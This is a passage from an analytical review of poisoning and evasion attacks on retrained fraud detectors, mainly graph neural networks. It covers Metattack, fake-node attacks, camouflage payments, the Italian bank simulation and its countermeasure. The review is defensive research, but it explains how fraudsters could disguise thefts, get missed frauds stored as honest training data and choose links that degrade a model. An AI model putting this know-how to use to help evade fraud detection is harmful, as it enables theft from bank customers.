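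Attackers can, however, affect accounts that belong to other people. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, and let the attacker change any edge with an attacker node at one end. Sending money to a stranger creates such an edge. In their experiments, attacks through five of the target's neighbours were harder than direct ones but still worked on some targets.

NIST calls a poisoning attack clean-label if the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. Most attacks on fraud detectors would qualify, because the labels come from chargebacks and investigations. The name is misleading here because undetected fraud ends up labeled legitimate. Fraudsters may also influence labels directly, for example by disputing a genuine purchase, which can get it labeled as fraud.

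The perturbation budget summarises all this control in one number, which can hide large differences in cost. Zügner and colleagues count each changed edge or attribute as one unit, but a small transfer is much cheaper than an account that has passed identity checks. Budgets given as a percentage can also sound smaller than they are. One percent of the 238 million transactions in Ahmad and Deodhar's bank data would be about 2.4 million.

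### Evasion that turns into training data

When a fraudster disguises a payment and the current model lets it through, this is evasion, because the weights have not changed. The same payment can later become poisoning if nobody reports it and the firm trains on it as an honest example, which can shift the weights. If a chargeback arrives before the next retraining, the firm instead gains a correctly labelled example of the disguise.

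Barreno and colleagues describe a planned poisoning attack on an email spam filter. A spammer first sends harmless messages containing words from a future spam campaign, so that the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. The main limitation is that the filter has to retrain on these messages before the campaign begins. A fraudster would face the same problem and usually would not know the bank's update policy.

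A fraudster who knows nothing about retraining can cause the same change in the weights by hiding well. Nobody chose the data for their effect on the next model, so the maximisation in the formula does not apply. It is clearer to call this contamination and reserve "poisoning" for deliberate attempts to influence training. The bank suffers the same damage either way and often cannot tell whether it was deliberate. But evidence of harm from contamination does not prove that an attacker can steer the result, and it may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same number of payments.

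### Label mistakes and drift

Banks also mislabel accounts by mistake. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) separates this noise from malicious attacks, although both lower the quality of the training data. The main difference is where the errors fall. Suppose 1,000 fraudulent accounts are divided equally among 20 fraud methods, and no honest account looks like any of them. If the bank mislabels 50 of these accounts at random, each method loses two or three of its 50 fraud labels on average, and the score that best fits its labels falls from 1 to about 0.95. If all 50 errors fall on one method, that score drops to 0 and the model misses the method completely.

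Honest labeling errors are unlikely to be random. They will tend to involve fraud methods that the current model already misses, because investigators rarely look for those methods. The errors can therefore resemble a targeted attack, so their pattern alone does not prove one.

Concept drift can also look like poisoning. When drift makes the old training data unrepresentative, a firm should adapt to the new data, but adapting does harm if poisoning has made the new data unrepresentative. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, warn that existing drift detectors cannot tell the two apart. These detectors monitor a model's errors or the statistics of incoming data, and when the change is large enough, many systems replace the old model with one trained on recent examples. False data could trigger this replacement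 too early or slow a model's response to a real change. Their work is about data streams in general and does not involve GNNs.

The term "adversarial drift" can refer to poisoning or evasion. Korycki and Krawczyk use it for false training data, which is poisoning. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses it for changes in incoming data caused by attackers trying to get past the current model, which is evasion. If fraud changes right after a bank deploys a new detector, the bank may be seeing evasion, which doesn't require tampering with the training data.

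### Backdoors and lowered scores

A backdoor is a poisoning attack with two steps. The attacker first gets a chosen pattern into the training data, so that the model learns to treat it as a sign of legitimate activity, and later includes the same pattern in a fraud. NIST notes that this requires control over data both during training and in use. The attacker's gain $U$ counts only frauds that carry the pattern, and the model should behave normally otherwise. One way to recognise a backdoor is to test the pattern on a model trained without the suspect data. If the pattern also fools that model, it exploits an existing weakness and is ordinary evasion.

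Other attacks lower a fraud score without changing the predicted class. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on calibration, the match between a model's scores and actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated fraud detector, about 90% of accounts with a score of 90% are fraudulent. The paper illustrates such an attack with a fraudster who adds links to both fraudulent and legitimate users, which lowers the score from 99% to 60%. The predicted class is still "fraud", but if the bank automatically blocks payments only above 90%, the payment now goes through or waits for a human reviewer.

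The attack by Dang and colleagues is evasion because the model's weights stay fixed throughout. They train a GNN, calibrate it on separate data and only then change edges at the target node, using white-box access. In a comparison of 100 attacks, their method lowered the model's confidence by 0.36 without changing any predicted class. Randomly chosen edges lowered it by 0.24, so much of the effect may not require detailed knowledge of the model. The datasets include citation networks and Reddit posts but no payments.

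The paper also tests the reverse attack, which makes a model too confident and would help a fraudster whom the model already classifies as honest. The calibration error rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, although Dang and colleagues call the attack consistently effective. Either attack could become poisoning if the firm later trained on the changed links. Altering the data used for calibration could also be poisoning, since calibration fits part of the model.

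### The argument in four premises

The claim that poisoning seriously threatens retrained fraud detectors depends on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false. Evidence from different systems does not necessarily support the claim when combined. For example, a study of a bank's tree-based model may support one premise, and an attack on a citation network may support another, without showing that anyone could poison a bank's GNN.

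1. Firms have to retrain their detectors. A model with fixed weights that kept its recall for years, with nothing but new alert thresholds, would refute this for the type of fraud in question. So would regular tests in which retrained models caught no more new fraud than old ones. The random forest that Weber and colleagues retrained on Elliptic came close to this after the dark market closed, but that was a single event with very few new cases.

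2. Fraudsters' activity enters the training data, with labels that help them. This would be false if a firm found nearly all fraud before retraining, or trained only on accounts it had investigated thoroughly. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that evasion is easier than poisoning, because creating fake Facebook accounts is easier than getting access to Facebook's training process. That is a good objection for a model trained once on protected data. It is much weaker if the platform retrains on user activity, because the fake accounts then supply training data themselves. NIST describes this route for attack detectors in industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from normal operation. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensor signals during that period can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

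3. An amount of activity that fraudsters can afford changes the model materially. To test this, researchers would train two GNNs, one with the attacker's accounts and payments and one without, and compare them on the same later transactions. The premise would fail if realistic budgets repeatedly made no more difference than the normal variation between training runs. Attacks that require millions of payments, deleted records or full access to the bank's data cannot establish it. *GANI* (2022), an attack that adds fake nodes to a graph, treats poisoning as more realistic than evasion but also more difficult, because the model retrains after the attack.

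4. The change lasts long enough to cause serious loss. Correct labels may arrive and undo the damage at the next retraining, or the poisoned data may drop out of a sliding window. Rules and other models may also stop the payments that the GNN misses. The premise would be false if, under realistic update policies, the extra fraud that got through before recovery cost the firm little, or cost the attacker more than it earned.

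## How undetected fraud becomes training data

A fraudster can put false examples into a bank's training data without touching the bank's database. If the current model misses a fraud and nobody reports it before the next retraining, the bank trains on it as an honest payment. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis on attacks against bank fraud detectors, therefore counts a successful evasion as a poisoning attack too if the bank retrains periodically. This definition includes cases where the fraudster did not plan to contaminate the training data.

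These labelling mistakes all favour the fraudster. Frauds that the model catches enter the training data with the right label, so the mislabelled examples are all frauds that it missed.

### How the threshold moves

Suppose a simple detector gives each payment a suspicion value and flags every payment above a threshold. Training sets the threshold midway between the average value for honest payments and the average value for frauds. With eight honest payments at 0.2 and four frauds that average 0.8, the threshold is 0.5.

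A fraudster now makes two payments at 0.45. Both pass, and the bank stores them as honest. The honest average rises to (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.45) / 10 = 0.25, so retraining moves the threshold to 0.525. The fraudster's next two payments, at 0.52, would have raised alerts under the old threshold but now pass.

| Training data | Honest average | Fraud average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
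| Two frauds at 0.45 stored as honest | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Two more at 0.52 stored as honest | 0.295 | 0.8 | 0.5475 |
| All four relabelled as fraud | 0.2 | 0.6425 | 0.421 |

Only the two payments at 0.52 get through because of poisoning. The payments at 0.45 would have passed anyway, so they are ordinary evasion. Poisoning also raises the threshold more slowly as the honest class grows. Two more frauds at 0.54 would raise it by 0.0175, compared with 0.025 in the first round.

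If the victims complain and the bank corrects all four labels, the threshold drops to 0.421 (last row of the table). This is below where it started, because the model now has examples of disguised fraud. It would catch all four payments if the fraudster tried them again. Correcting only the first two labels would lower the threshold to 0.474. A late correction can therefore make the model catch more fraud than it did before the attack, but it doesn't recover the money stolen while the threshold was too high. Honest payments that score between 0.421 and 0.5 also now raise false alarms.

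### Thirty victims at an Italian bank

Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated this kind of attack with real transfers from an Italian bank. The main dataset has about 476,000 transfers made by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The honest transfers are real and had been checked by hand by experts. Only 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds are real, and the researchers generated the rest to imitate two common schemes, stolen login details and hijacked transfers.

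They attacked six detectors, none of them a GNN:

- logistic regression
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates fraud from honest activity with a flat boundary
- a random forest
- XGBoost
- a small neural network
- an "active learning" system that combines the random forest with an autoencoder

Each of the six detectors scored a transfer using the transfer's details and summaries of the same customer's past transfers. In a test without the attack, the detectors caught 90% to 94% of the fraud, but only 12% to 21% of their alerts were correct.

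The simulated attacker controlled the accounts of thirty randomly chosen customers for two months, as a real attacker might with banking malware. The attacker could watch the victims' spending and choose the number, size and timing of the fraudulent transfers. Before submitting a transfer, the attacker tested it on a surrogate model and reduced the amount if it looked suspicious. If the bank's detector flagged a transfer, the bank blocked the account and the attack on that customer ended. Otherwise, the bank stored the transfer as legitimate, and the attacker stole from the customer again after the next retraining.

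The bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks, giving older transfers gradually less weight. A transfer from two months earlier still had about 72% of the weight of a new one, so the earliest thefts kept most of their weight through the end of the simulation.

When the attacker had limited knowledge of the detector, average thefts over three simulations with fortnightly retraining ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 per attack. The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, but often only after the attacker had stolen a lot of money. With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to €1,029,231 and the detectors caught nothing. The attacker's surrogate model was then an exact copy of the bank's, so the attacker could use it to check in advance which transfers would pass.

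The table shows the average amount stolen when the attacker uses the greediest of three strategies and the detector is retrained every two weeks. "No knowledge" is the black-box setting, and the last two columns show results with a countermeasure that Paladini and colleagues propose.

| Detector | No knowledge | Full knowledge | No knowledge, with countermeasure | Full knowledge, with countermeasure |
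|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | €279,612 | €54,517 | €210,141 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €871,092 | €36,243 | €360,892 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €488,120 | €151,071 | €374,888 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €347,093 | €4,330 | €126,509 |
| SVM | €349,876 | €1,029,231 | €30,637 | €161,967 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €468,046 | €0 | €146,059 |

Even the black-box attacker trained its surrogate on real transfers that the same bank had processed in 2012 and 2013, and Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would find such data hard to get. Grey-box attackers, who also knew the detector's attributes and update policy, did not do consistently better. A fraudster with data from a different bank might do considerably worse, but the experiment did not test this.

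The simulation also leaves out complaints from victims. A victim is protected only when the detector flags a transfer, so no stored theft ever receives its correct label. The researchers defend this by saying that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But the thirty victims lost €388,342 in two months, nearly €13,000 each, and it is hard to believe that nobody would phone the bank. The assumption fits money laundering better, because the account holders may be complicit.

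### How much of the theft was due to poisoning?

In the limited-knowledge simulations, the attacker's weekly takings grew by 21% to 128% on average. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to poisoning, with the detector gradually learning to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal, but they had also programmed the attacker to escalate. After each successful round, the most cautious strategy aimed to raise the amounts by 75% and the greediest by 175%, within set limits, and all the strategies increased the number of transfers. Takings would therefore have grown against any detector that let those transfers through, even one that had not learned from the earlier thefts.

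Paladini and colleagues measured how much an attacker could steal from a detector that was being retrained. Their results cannot show how much of that theft was due to the retraining, because they only compared weekly and fortnightly retraining and did not run the same attack against a detector that the bank never retrains, which is the obvious control. They also did not retrain a detector with the attacker's transfers removed, which would have isolated the effect of the poisoned data.

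An undetected fraud can also help the attacker without changing any weights. The bank computes each customer's spending summaries from transfers it considers legitimate, so the summaries include missed frauds. Two of the detectors, logistic regression and the SVM, used the gap between a transfer and the customer's average over the past 30 days. If a customer has made four transfers of €500, a theft of €3,000 would be €2,500 above average. If the attacker first gets away with €1,500, the average rises to €700 and the gap shrinks to €2,300. A model that is never retrained would be just as exposed. So would a GNN with fixed weights, because the stored payment becomes part of the graph from which it collects information.

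If learning from stored thefts were the main cause, more frequent retraining should probably have helped the attacker. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining, with one exception. Against the neural network, an attacker with full knowledge stole €728,843 to €913,697 under weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 under fortnightly retraining.

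Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, found a much larger difference. The attack lasted eight weeks, with fifteen victims and eight detectors, again none of them a GNN. In the "national" category, which accounted for nearly all the money, an attacker with full knowledge stole 3.8 to 5.7 times as much under weekly retraining. Ventura attributes this to faster poisoning.

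There is a simpler explanation. The attacker in this simulation acts once per retraining, which allows eight rounds of theft under a weekly policy and four under a fortnightly one. If each round brings in $g$ times as much as the one before, the ratio between the two totals is

$$\frac{1+g+g^2+\dots+g^7}{1+g+g^2+g^3} = 1+g^4$$

A ratio of 3.8 requires $g$ to be about 1.29, and a ratio of 5.7 requires about 1.47. An attacker who stole 29% to 47% more each time would produce the whole difference even if the model learned nothing from the thefts, as long as the transfers kept passing.

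The black-box results in the same thesis support this reading. In those experiments, the attacker followed a weekly schedule regardless of what the bank did. In the main version of the attack, the national totals under weekly and fortnightly retraining differed by less than a fifth for all eight detectors, and neither policy was consistently worse. How often the bank retrained therefore seems to have mattered little once the attacker's pace was the same. This comparison still can't replace a test with a fixed model, because both policies retrain on the stolen transfers.

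The euro amounts in the thesis also call for some caution. The largest total is about €11.3 million, or more than €750,000 per victim, in data where the average transfer is under €1,800. The listed data contain no account balances, so the simulated attacker could apparently take more than an account held.

The small number of stored thefts is another reason to doubt that the weights changed much in the Italian bank experiment. Paladini and colleagues report that when the attacker had limited knowledge, stored thefts made up between 0.011% and 0.024% of all transfers. That is about 55 to 114 transfers, compared with some 4,800 correctly labeled frauds. A few dozen well-placed examples could still shift a model's predictions for the kind of payment they imitate, but it would be surprising if they explained most of the money stolen.

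### Training on invented frauds

The countermeasure gives the detector examples of disguised fraud before an attacker does. At each retraining, the bank picks legitimate transfers at random and keeps their amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate. It changes details that are harder to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. The current detector then scores the altered transfers. The bank labels the ones that pass as legitimate "fraud" and puts them in the training data in place of the originals.

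An attacker with limited knowledge of the detector then got almost nothing past XGBoost, at most €3,270. Thefts from the neural network fell by between 45% and 92%. The active-learning system benefited least, and in one setting its losses rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The results table shows this increase, but the paper's introduction gives the figure as the smallest reduction. An attacker with full knowledge stole between 18% and 84% less than before, though the detectors almost never stopped a transfer.

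Most of the benefit came from catching the first theft. In the limited-knowledge tests, the median time to detection fell to between two and five days. The defence mainly counters evasion, but it also protects the training data, because a transfer that the bank blocks never enters that data as legitimate.

The countermeasure was less effective once a theft had succeeded. In one test of the SVM, the attacker's takings grew by 256% a week with the countermeasure and by 83% without it, although the total stolen was 68% lower with it. Paladini and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that the detector was already poisoned. The growth figure is weak evidence, however, because it depends largely on four people; the SVM had protected the other 86 of the 90 victims across three simulations.

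The protection also causes honest customers some trouble. False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. For a bank with 10,000 honest transfers a day and a false-positive rate of 5%, that would mean 567 to 914 false alarms a day instead of 500. The researchers had already ruled out settings that more than doubled false positives. A bank that loses little to this kind of attack might reasonably decide that the protection is not worth the extra alarms.

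Neither of two existing defences helped consistently. One removed outliers from the training data, but the fraudulent transfers resembled the victims' ordinary ones, so there were few outliers to remove. The other was a standard form of adversarial training from image recognition, which the researchers could test only on the neural network.

### Is the training set too large to poison?

Some researchers consider poisoning an unrealistic threat to fraud detectors. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, studied evasion attacks on GNNs with fixed weights partly for this reason. Citing earlier work on fake-news detectors, they describe poisoning as costly and difficult because the training data is large and hard to access. They add that poisoning requires retraining the target model on the altered graph, which might be demanding in practice.

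Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) make the same case for payments in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*. They argue that fraudsters generally cannot access the training set, and that even many of them working together would struggle to add enough transactions to affect the model, because the systems process so many every day. One of the four authors works at Worldline, a payment company, so this view probably reflects some knowledge of real systems.

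The objection about access is easier to answer, because retraining adds outsiders' activity to the training data, as in the earlier Facebook example. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) makes the same argument, and Lunghi and colleagues themselves say that fraud detectors must continuously adapt to customers' changing habits. Choi and colleagues point out that poisoning requires retraining, but that is no obstacle if the bank already retrains every week.

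Getting false data into the training set this way is still not easy. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) notes that the false data must escape detection by the industrial attack detectors mentioned earlier. An attacker who does not know the retraining schedule also has to inject the data several times. Repetition is less of a burden for fraudsters, who would be making fraudulent payments anyway.

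The argument about cost is also weaker when the poisoned data comes from missed fraud. Choi and colleagues treat poisoned data as an expense, but here each false example is a successful theft. In the limited-knowledge simulations at the Italian bank, a stored theft brought in roughly €500 to €3,900 on average. Poisoning costs the attacker money only if they hold back, for instance by first making small or harmless payments to prepare the model for larger ones.

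A more serious objection is that missed frauds have less effect as the training data grows. Suppose the simple detector from the worked example had learned from 80,000 honest payments instead of eight. Two missed frauds at 0.45 would then raise its threshold by only about 0.000003. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.525 would take 20,000 such frauds.

Most modern detectors, including random forests and GNNs, can set different boundaries for different kinds of payment, so they can treat the same amount as normal in one context and suspicious in another. Whether they catch a fraud method therefore depends mainly on how many examples of similar activity the bank has labelled as fraud. In the previous section's scenario, 20 false examples were enough to hide a fraud method with 30 correct labels, and adding a million unrelated grocery payments would have made little difference to that result.

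Lunghi and colleagues are therefore probably right about common card fraud, where a large payment firm has thousands of confirmed cases and receives more every day. Their argument is weaker for a new or rare method with only a few dozen confirmed cases. A gang could commit as many undetected frauds through its usual activity, and if nobody complains, the bank may not collect many more correct labels.

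Skill also limits what attackers can steal. Biarese simulated attacks on five detectors, again none of them GNNs, that the bank retrained every two weeks. Attackers who used a surrogate's gradients, which show how each attribute affects the score, stole far less than those who used only its decisions, except when the attacker had full knowledge. Biarese suggests that the surrogates in the gradient-based attacks were less accurate. A fraudster who can't build a good imitation of the bank's detector may therefore gain little from more sophisticated methods.

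### Reports of real attacks

None of these works reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning a fraud detector in use at a bank or payment firm. The nearest evidence is in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018), which mentions reported attacks on bots, antivirus engines and spam filters. The paper uses "attacks" for attempts to avoid detection as well as for malicious training data, so it does not show how many of those cases involved poisoning.

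Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, an article about online shops, describes an experiment in which testers found that an attacker with enough knowledge of machine learning and optimisation could poison a model fairly easily. Complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors, and simple ones to attacks that make the model unusable. The experiment supports the technical possibility of poisoning but does not show how often criminals try it.

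The lack of a confirmed case of poisoning is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the thefts would look to the bank like any other fraud that its detector missed. To find out whether the thefts had changed the model, the bank would have to train a second model without the suspect payments, which it can do only if it has kept the old training data and labels.

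## How changed accounts and payments alter what a retrained model learns

A new payment makes the sending and receiving accounts neighbours in the graph, so their scores can change the next time the GNN collects information from nearby accounts. If the bank later retrains on that payment, the payment also influences the weights, which the GNN applies to every customer, including people who have never dealt with either account. Both effects can do harm even if every label in the training data is correct.

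### A worked example with correct labels

Suppose each fraudulent account has a suspicion value of 0.8 and a single link, to another account at 0.8. Message passing averages the two values, so the result is still 0.8. Honest accounts average 0.2. The detector flags every account above 0.5, the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

Each fraudster now camouflages itself by sending small payments to two honest accounts, each with a value of 0.2. The fraudster's new value is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.5, which is no longer above the threshold. This is evasion, because the detector has not changed.

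Victims then complain, and the bank labels all these accounts "fraud" before it retrains the detector. The fraud average in the training data is now 0.5. The honest average stays at about 0.2 because the accounts that received the small payments are a tiny share of all honest customers. Retraining therefore moves the threshold to (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35. The detector catches the camouflaged fraudsters again, but it also flags an honest account at 0.4 that has no connection to them.

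| | Fraudsters without camouflage (0.8) | Fraudsters with camouflage (0.5) | Unrelated honest account (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, 0.5 | Flagged | Missed | Passes |
| New threshold, 0.35 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Correct labels lower the threshold here, whereas the mislabeled missed frauds in the previous section raised it. The lower threshold harms honest customers and helps a fraudster only indirectly. If the bank cannot handle the extra alerts and moves the threshold back to 0.5, the camouflaged accounts pass again.

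Retraining a real GNN can also change how much it relies on neighbours. If camouflage makes fraudulent neighbourhoods look ordinary, training will tend to give less weight to neighbours and more to the account's own data. This would help the detector catch camouflaged fraudsters whose own data is suspicious, but it could make the detector miss a mule whose only suspicious feature is its neighbours. For example, if a mule's own data has a suspicion score of 0.2 and its neighbours average 0.8, a model that weights both equally gives the mule 0.5, while one that gives the neighbours a quarter of the weight gives it 0.35.

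### How Metattack finds harmful links

The fraudsters in the example changed the threshold by accident. An attacker could instead search for the links that would most damage the retrained model. Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 attack, now known as Metattack, does this.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. On the graph $G$, step $t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}, G\big)$$

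where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The graph enters at every step. One extra link alters the first adjustment, which alters the starting point for the next, and so on up to the final weights $\theta_T$.

Metattack follows this chain backwards. Write $a_{uv}$ for the link between nodes $u$ and $v$, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, and $E$ for the model's error after training. If $a_{uv}$ could change by a tiny amount, the error would respond at the rate

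$$\frac{dE}{da_{uv}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_{uv}}}_{\text{changed neighbourhood}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{da_{uv}}}_{\text{changed weights}}$$

Metattack estimates the effect of adding or removing a link from the rate at which the retrained model's error would change as the link's strength changed. This is only an estimate because a real link is either present or absent. Metattack recalculates these estimates before each change, using a simplified GNN as a stand-in for the target model. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) says the method treats the links like a hyperparameter, a training setting that engineers normally tune to improve a model.

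Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on networks of scientific papers and political blogs, not on financial data. They changed 5% of the links (about 400) in Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers, and then trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the altered network. The GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. On the blogs, it rose from 6.4% to 22.5%.

A version of the attack that left out the "changed weights" term raised the error on Cora-ML only to 17.2%. A link that misleads a trained model therefore won't necessarily harm a retrained one. But the attacker may not need the exact calculation. Approximations that sum a link's direct effect over all training steps take less computation and still raised the error to between 20.7% and 21.8%.

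About 80% of the changes added links, mostly between papers on different topics. Mixing topics does not fully explain the damage. Another method used every paper's topic to add random links between topics and remove random links within them, but it raised the error only to 18.0%. The harmful links also looked much like ordinary ones in the measures that Zügner and Günnemann compared, such as how many links their endpoints had. The two researchers could not say what made these links so damaging, which suggests that a bank would struggle to pick out similarly harmful payments one by one.

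### Testing old and new weights on both graphs

Most poisoning experiments leave the attacker's changes in the graph during testing, so they measure the combined effect of the new weights and the altered graph. To separate these effects, researchers have to test both the old and the new weights on the original graph and on the altered one.

Testing the new weights on the original graph shows what harm remains if a bank finds and removes the attacker's accounts but keeps using the model trained on them.

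Metattack's main results have the usual limitation, but Zügner and Günnemann also ran all four tests once, after changing 25% of the links in Cora-ML. The figures are accuracy:

| | Original graph | Changed graph |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| New weights | 0.52 | Below 0.5 |

The old model lost only two percentage points on the changed graph. The retrained model lost 33 points even on the original graph, so nearly all the damage came from its weights. This is good evidence that an attacker can ruin a GNN's training by changing only links, with every label correct. However, the attack required about 2,000 changed links in a network of 8,000, and a bank that checked the new model before using it would probably notice the drop.

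### Adding fake accounts

Metattack can connect any two nodes or cut any link between them. In a payment network, this would mean making two strangers pay each other, or deleting a payment from the bank's records. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, considered an attacker who can only register new accounts and connect them to existing ones. They write the enlarged table of links as

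$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B^{\top} \\ B & C \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker cannot change block $A$, which holds the links between real nodes. The attacker chooses the links between fake and real nodes ($B$), the links among fake nodes ($C$), and the fake nodes' attributes. A real customer's own data stay the same, but message passing now combines them with data from the fake accounts.

At each step, the basic attack adds the one link and one attribute that seem most likely to cause errors with the current weights. Another version also trains a model to tell fake nodes from real ones and avoids attributes that would reveal the fakes. This made the fakes harder to recognise, and the attack was about as effective as the basic one.

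Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two networks of papers, Cora (a slightly different version of the one above) and Citeseer. They chose 100 random nodes as targets and added about 70 or 80 fake nodes, equal to 2.5% of the network, with an average of ten links each. The GCN's accuracy on the targets fell below 10% without any retraining. They then retrained it once on the graph with the fake nodes, because companies retrain such models periodically, and its accuracy on the targets was still only 1% to 11%.

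In one run on Citeseer, accuracy was 0.80 on the original graph, 0.10 after the attack and 0.12 after retraining. Almost all the damage came from the changed neighbourhoods, whereas in the Metattack test it came from the weights. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues chose links to mislead the existing model about particular nodes, while Metattack chooses links for their effect on training.

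Wang and colleagues did not test the retrained GCN on the graph without the fake nodes, so their results don't show whether deleting the fake accounts would have ended the harm. The new weights might have worked normally on the original graph or been as bad as Metattack's.

Retraining helped slightly in some cases. When the attack used only three fake nodes against a single target, accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.11 before retraining and from 0.08 to 0.20 afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that genuine nodes still dominated the training data. Three fake accounts can distort one customer's neighbourhood without much affecting the model's weights.

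A node's existing links also offer some protection. In the Citeseer run, accuracy for nodes with up to five links fell from 0.78 to below 0.04, but the GCN still classified every node with more than 20 links correctly, though there were probably few such nodes. In a payment network, a busy shop should be harder to disguise or frame than a newly opened account, but money mules often use accounts with little history.

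Researchers often assume the attacker can also choose the fake nodes' labels. NIPA, an attack covered in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to choose links and labels for its fake nodes one after another. Wang and colleagues gave their fake nodes either random labels or the label they wanted the target to receive. A fraudster would have to get the bank to assign the label they want, most likely by looking honest until the next retraining.

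### Attacks on anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors often look for unusual patterns of links, which gives an attacker something specific to hide. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, attacked OddBall, a detector that fits a simple regression instead of a GNN. For each node $i$, OddBall counts the neighbours, $N_i$, and the links in the neighbourhood, $E_i$, including those between neighbours. It then fits a curve to all the nodes, which gives the number of links to expect around a node with that many neighbours:

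$$\hat E_i = e^{\beta_0} N_i^{\beta_1}$$

The anomaly score rises with the gap between the actual and expected numbers:

$$S_i = \frac{\max(E_i, \hat E_i)}{\min(E_i, \hat E_i)} \, \ln\big(|E_i - \hat E_i| + 1\big)$$

Suppose an account receives money from ten others that have no links to one another, so $N$ and $E$ are both 10. If the curve predicts 15.8 links, the score is about 3.0. A gang that controls the ten accounts can make six payments among them, which raises $E$ to 16 and lowers the score to about 0.2. This makes the account look ordinary without changing the curve.

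Any change to the graph also changes the data that OddBall fits its curve to, so Zhu and colleagues count such changes as poisoning. Their attack searches for a small set of links to add or remove that lowers the scores of chosen nodes after refitting. They tested it on five graphs of about 1,000 nodes each. The closest to finance was Bitcoin-Alpha, which contains Bitcoin traders' ratings of whom they trust but no payments.

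The attack lowered its targets' anomaly scores by up to 90% while changing less than 2% of the links for ten targets, or less than 5% for thirty. On Bitcoin-Alpha, it needed only about four changed links per target, although the simulated attacker knew the whole network and could change any link in it.

Most of this reduction probably came from changing the targets' own neighbourhoods. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the curve with two methods that resist outliers, and these reduced the attack's effect only slightly. If the attack had worked mainly by bending the curve, these methods should have helped much more. So although the experiment includes refitting, it is weak evidence that refitting caused the harm.

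The same changes also affected GAL, a GNN-based detector. Changing 2% of the links lowered the anomaly probabilities that GAL gave the targets by about a quarter on Bitcoin-Alpha and on a network of Wikipedia votes. But GAL's labels came from OddBall's scores, so GAL was in effect learning to imitate the detector that the attack was designed to fool. This should have made the attack transfer more easily than it would to a model trained on confirmed fraud.

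### A shortcut through training

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, extended the attack to supervised GNN detectors. Metattack has to retrace every training step because a GNN's final weights have no simple formula. This successor uses a surrogate model simple enough to have one. Write $X$ for the nodes' attributes, $Y$ for the training labels and $\tilde A$ for the table of links, scaled so that multiplying by it averages over neighbours. The surrogate's best weights are then

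$$W^* = \big((\tilde A^2 X)^{\top} D \, \tilde A^2 X + \xi I\big)^{-1} (\tilde A^2 X)^{\top} D \, Y$$

Here $D$ gives the rare anomalies more weight, $\xi$ keeps the model's weights from becoming too large, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The attacker can substitute this formula into the problem to reduce its two levels, attack and training, to one, and then see directly how a changed link would affect the trained surrogate.

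Zhu and colleagues then gave the altered graphs to six detectors that the attack had not used. Two were designed for fraud detection. Alipay researchers developed GEM to find malicious accounts, and FdGars looks for fraudulent app reviews. But the data were again Cora and Citeseer, with 150 artificial anomalies in each. The table gives ROC-AUC scores on Cora. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

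| Detector | No links changed | 2–5% changed | 20–25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, rare class weighted up | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Graph attention network, rare class weighted up | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| FdGars | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Player2vec | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GraphSMOTE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Changing up to 5% of the links lowered ROC-AUC by at most 0.04 for four of the six detectors. Most of the detectors became useless only after the attacker had rewired more than a thousand of the network's 5,803 links.

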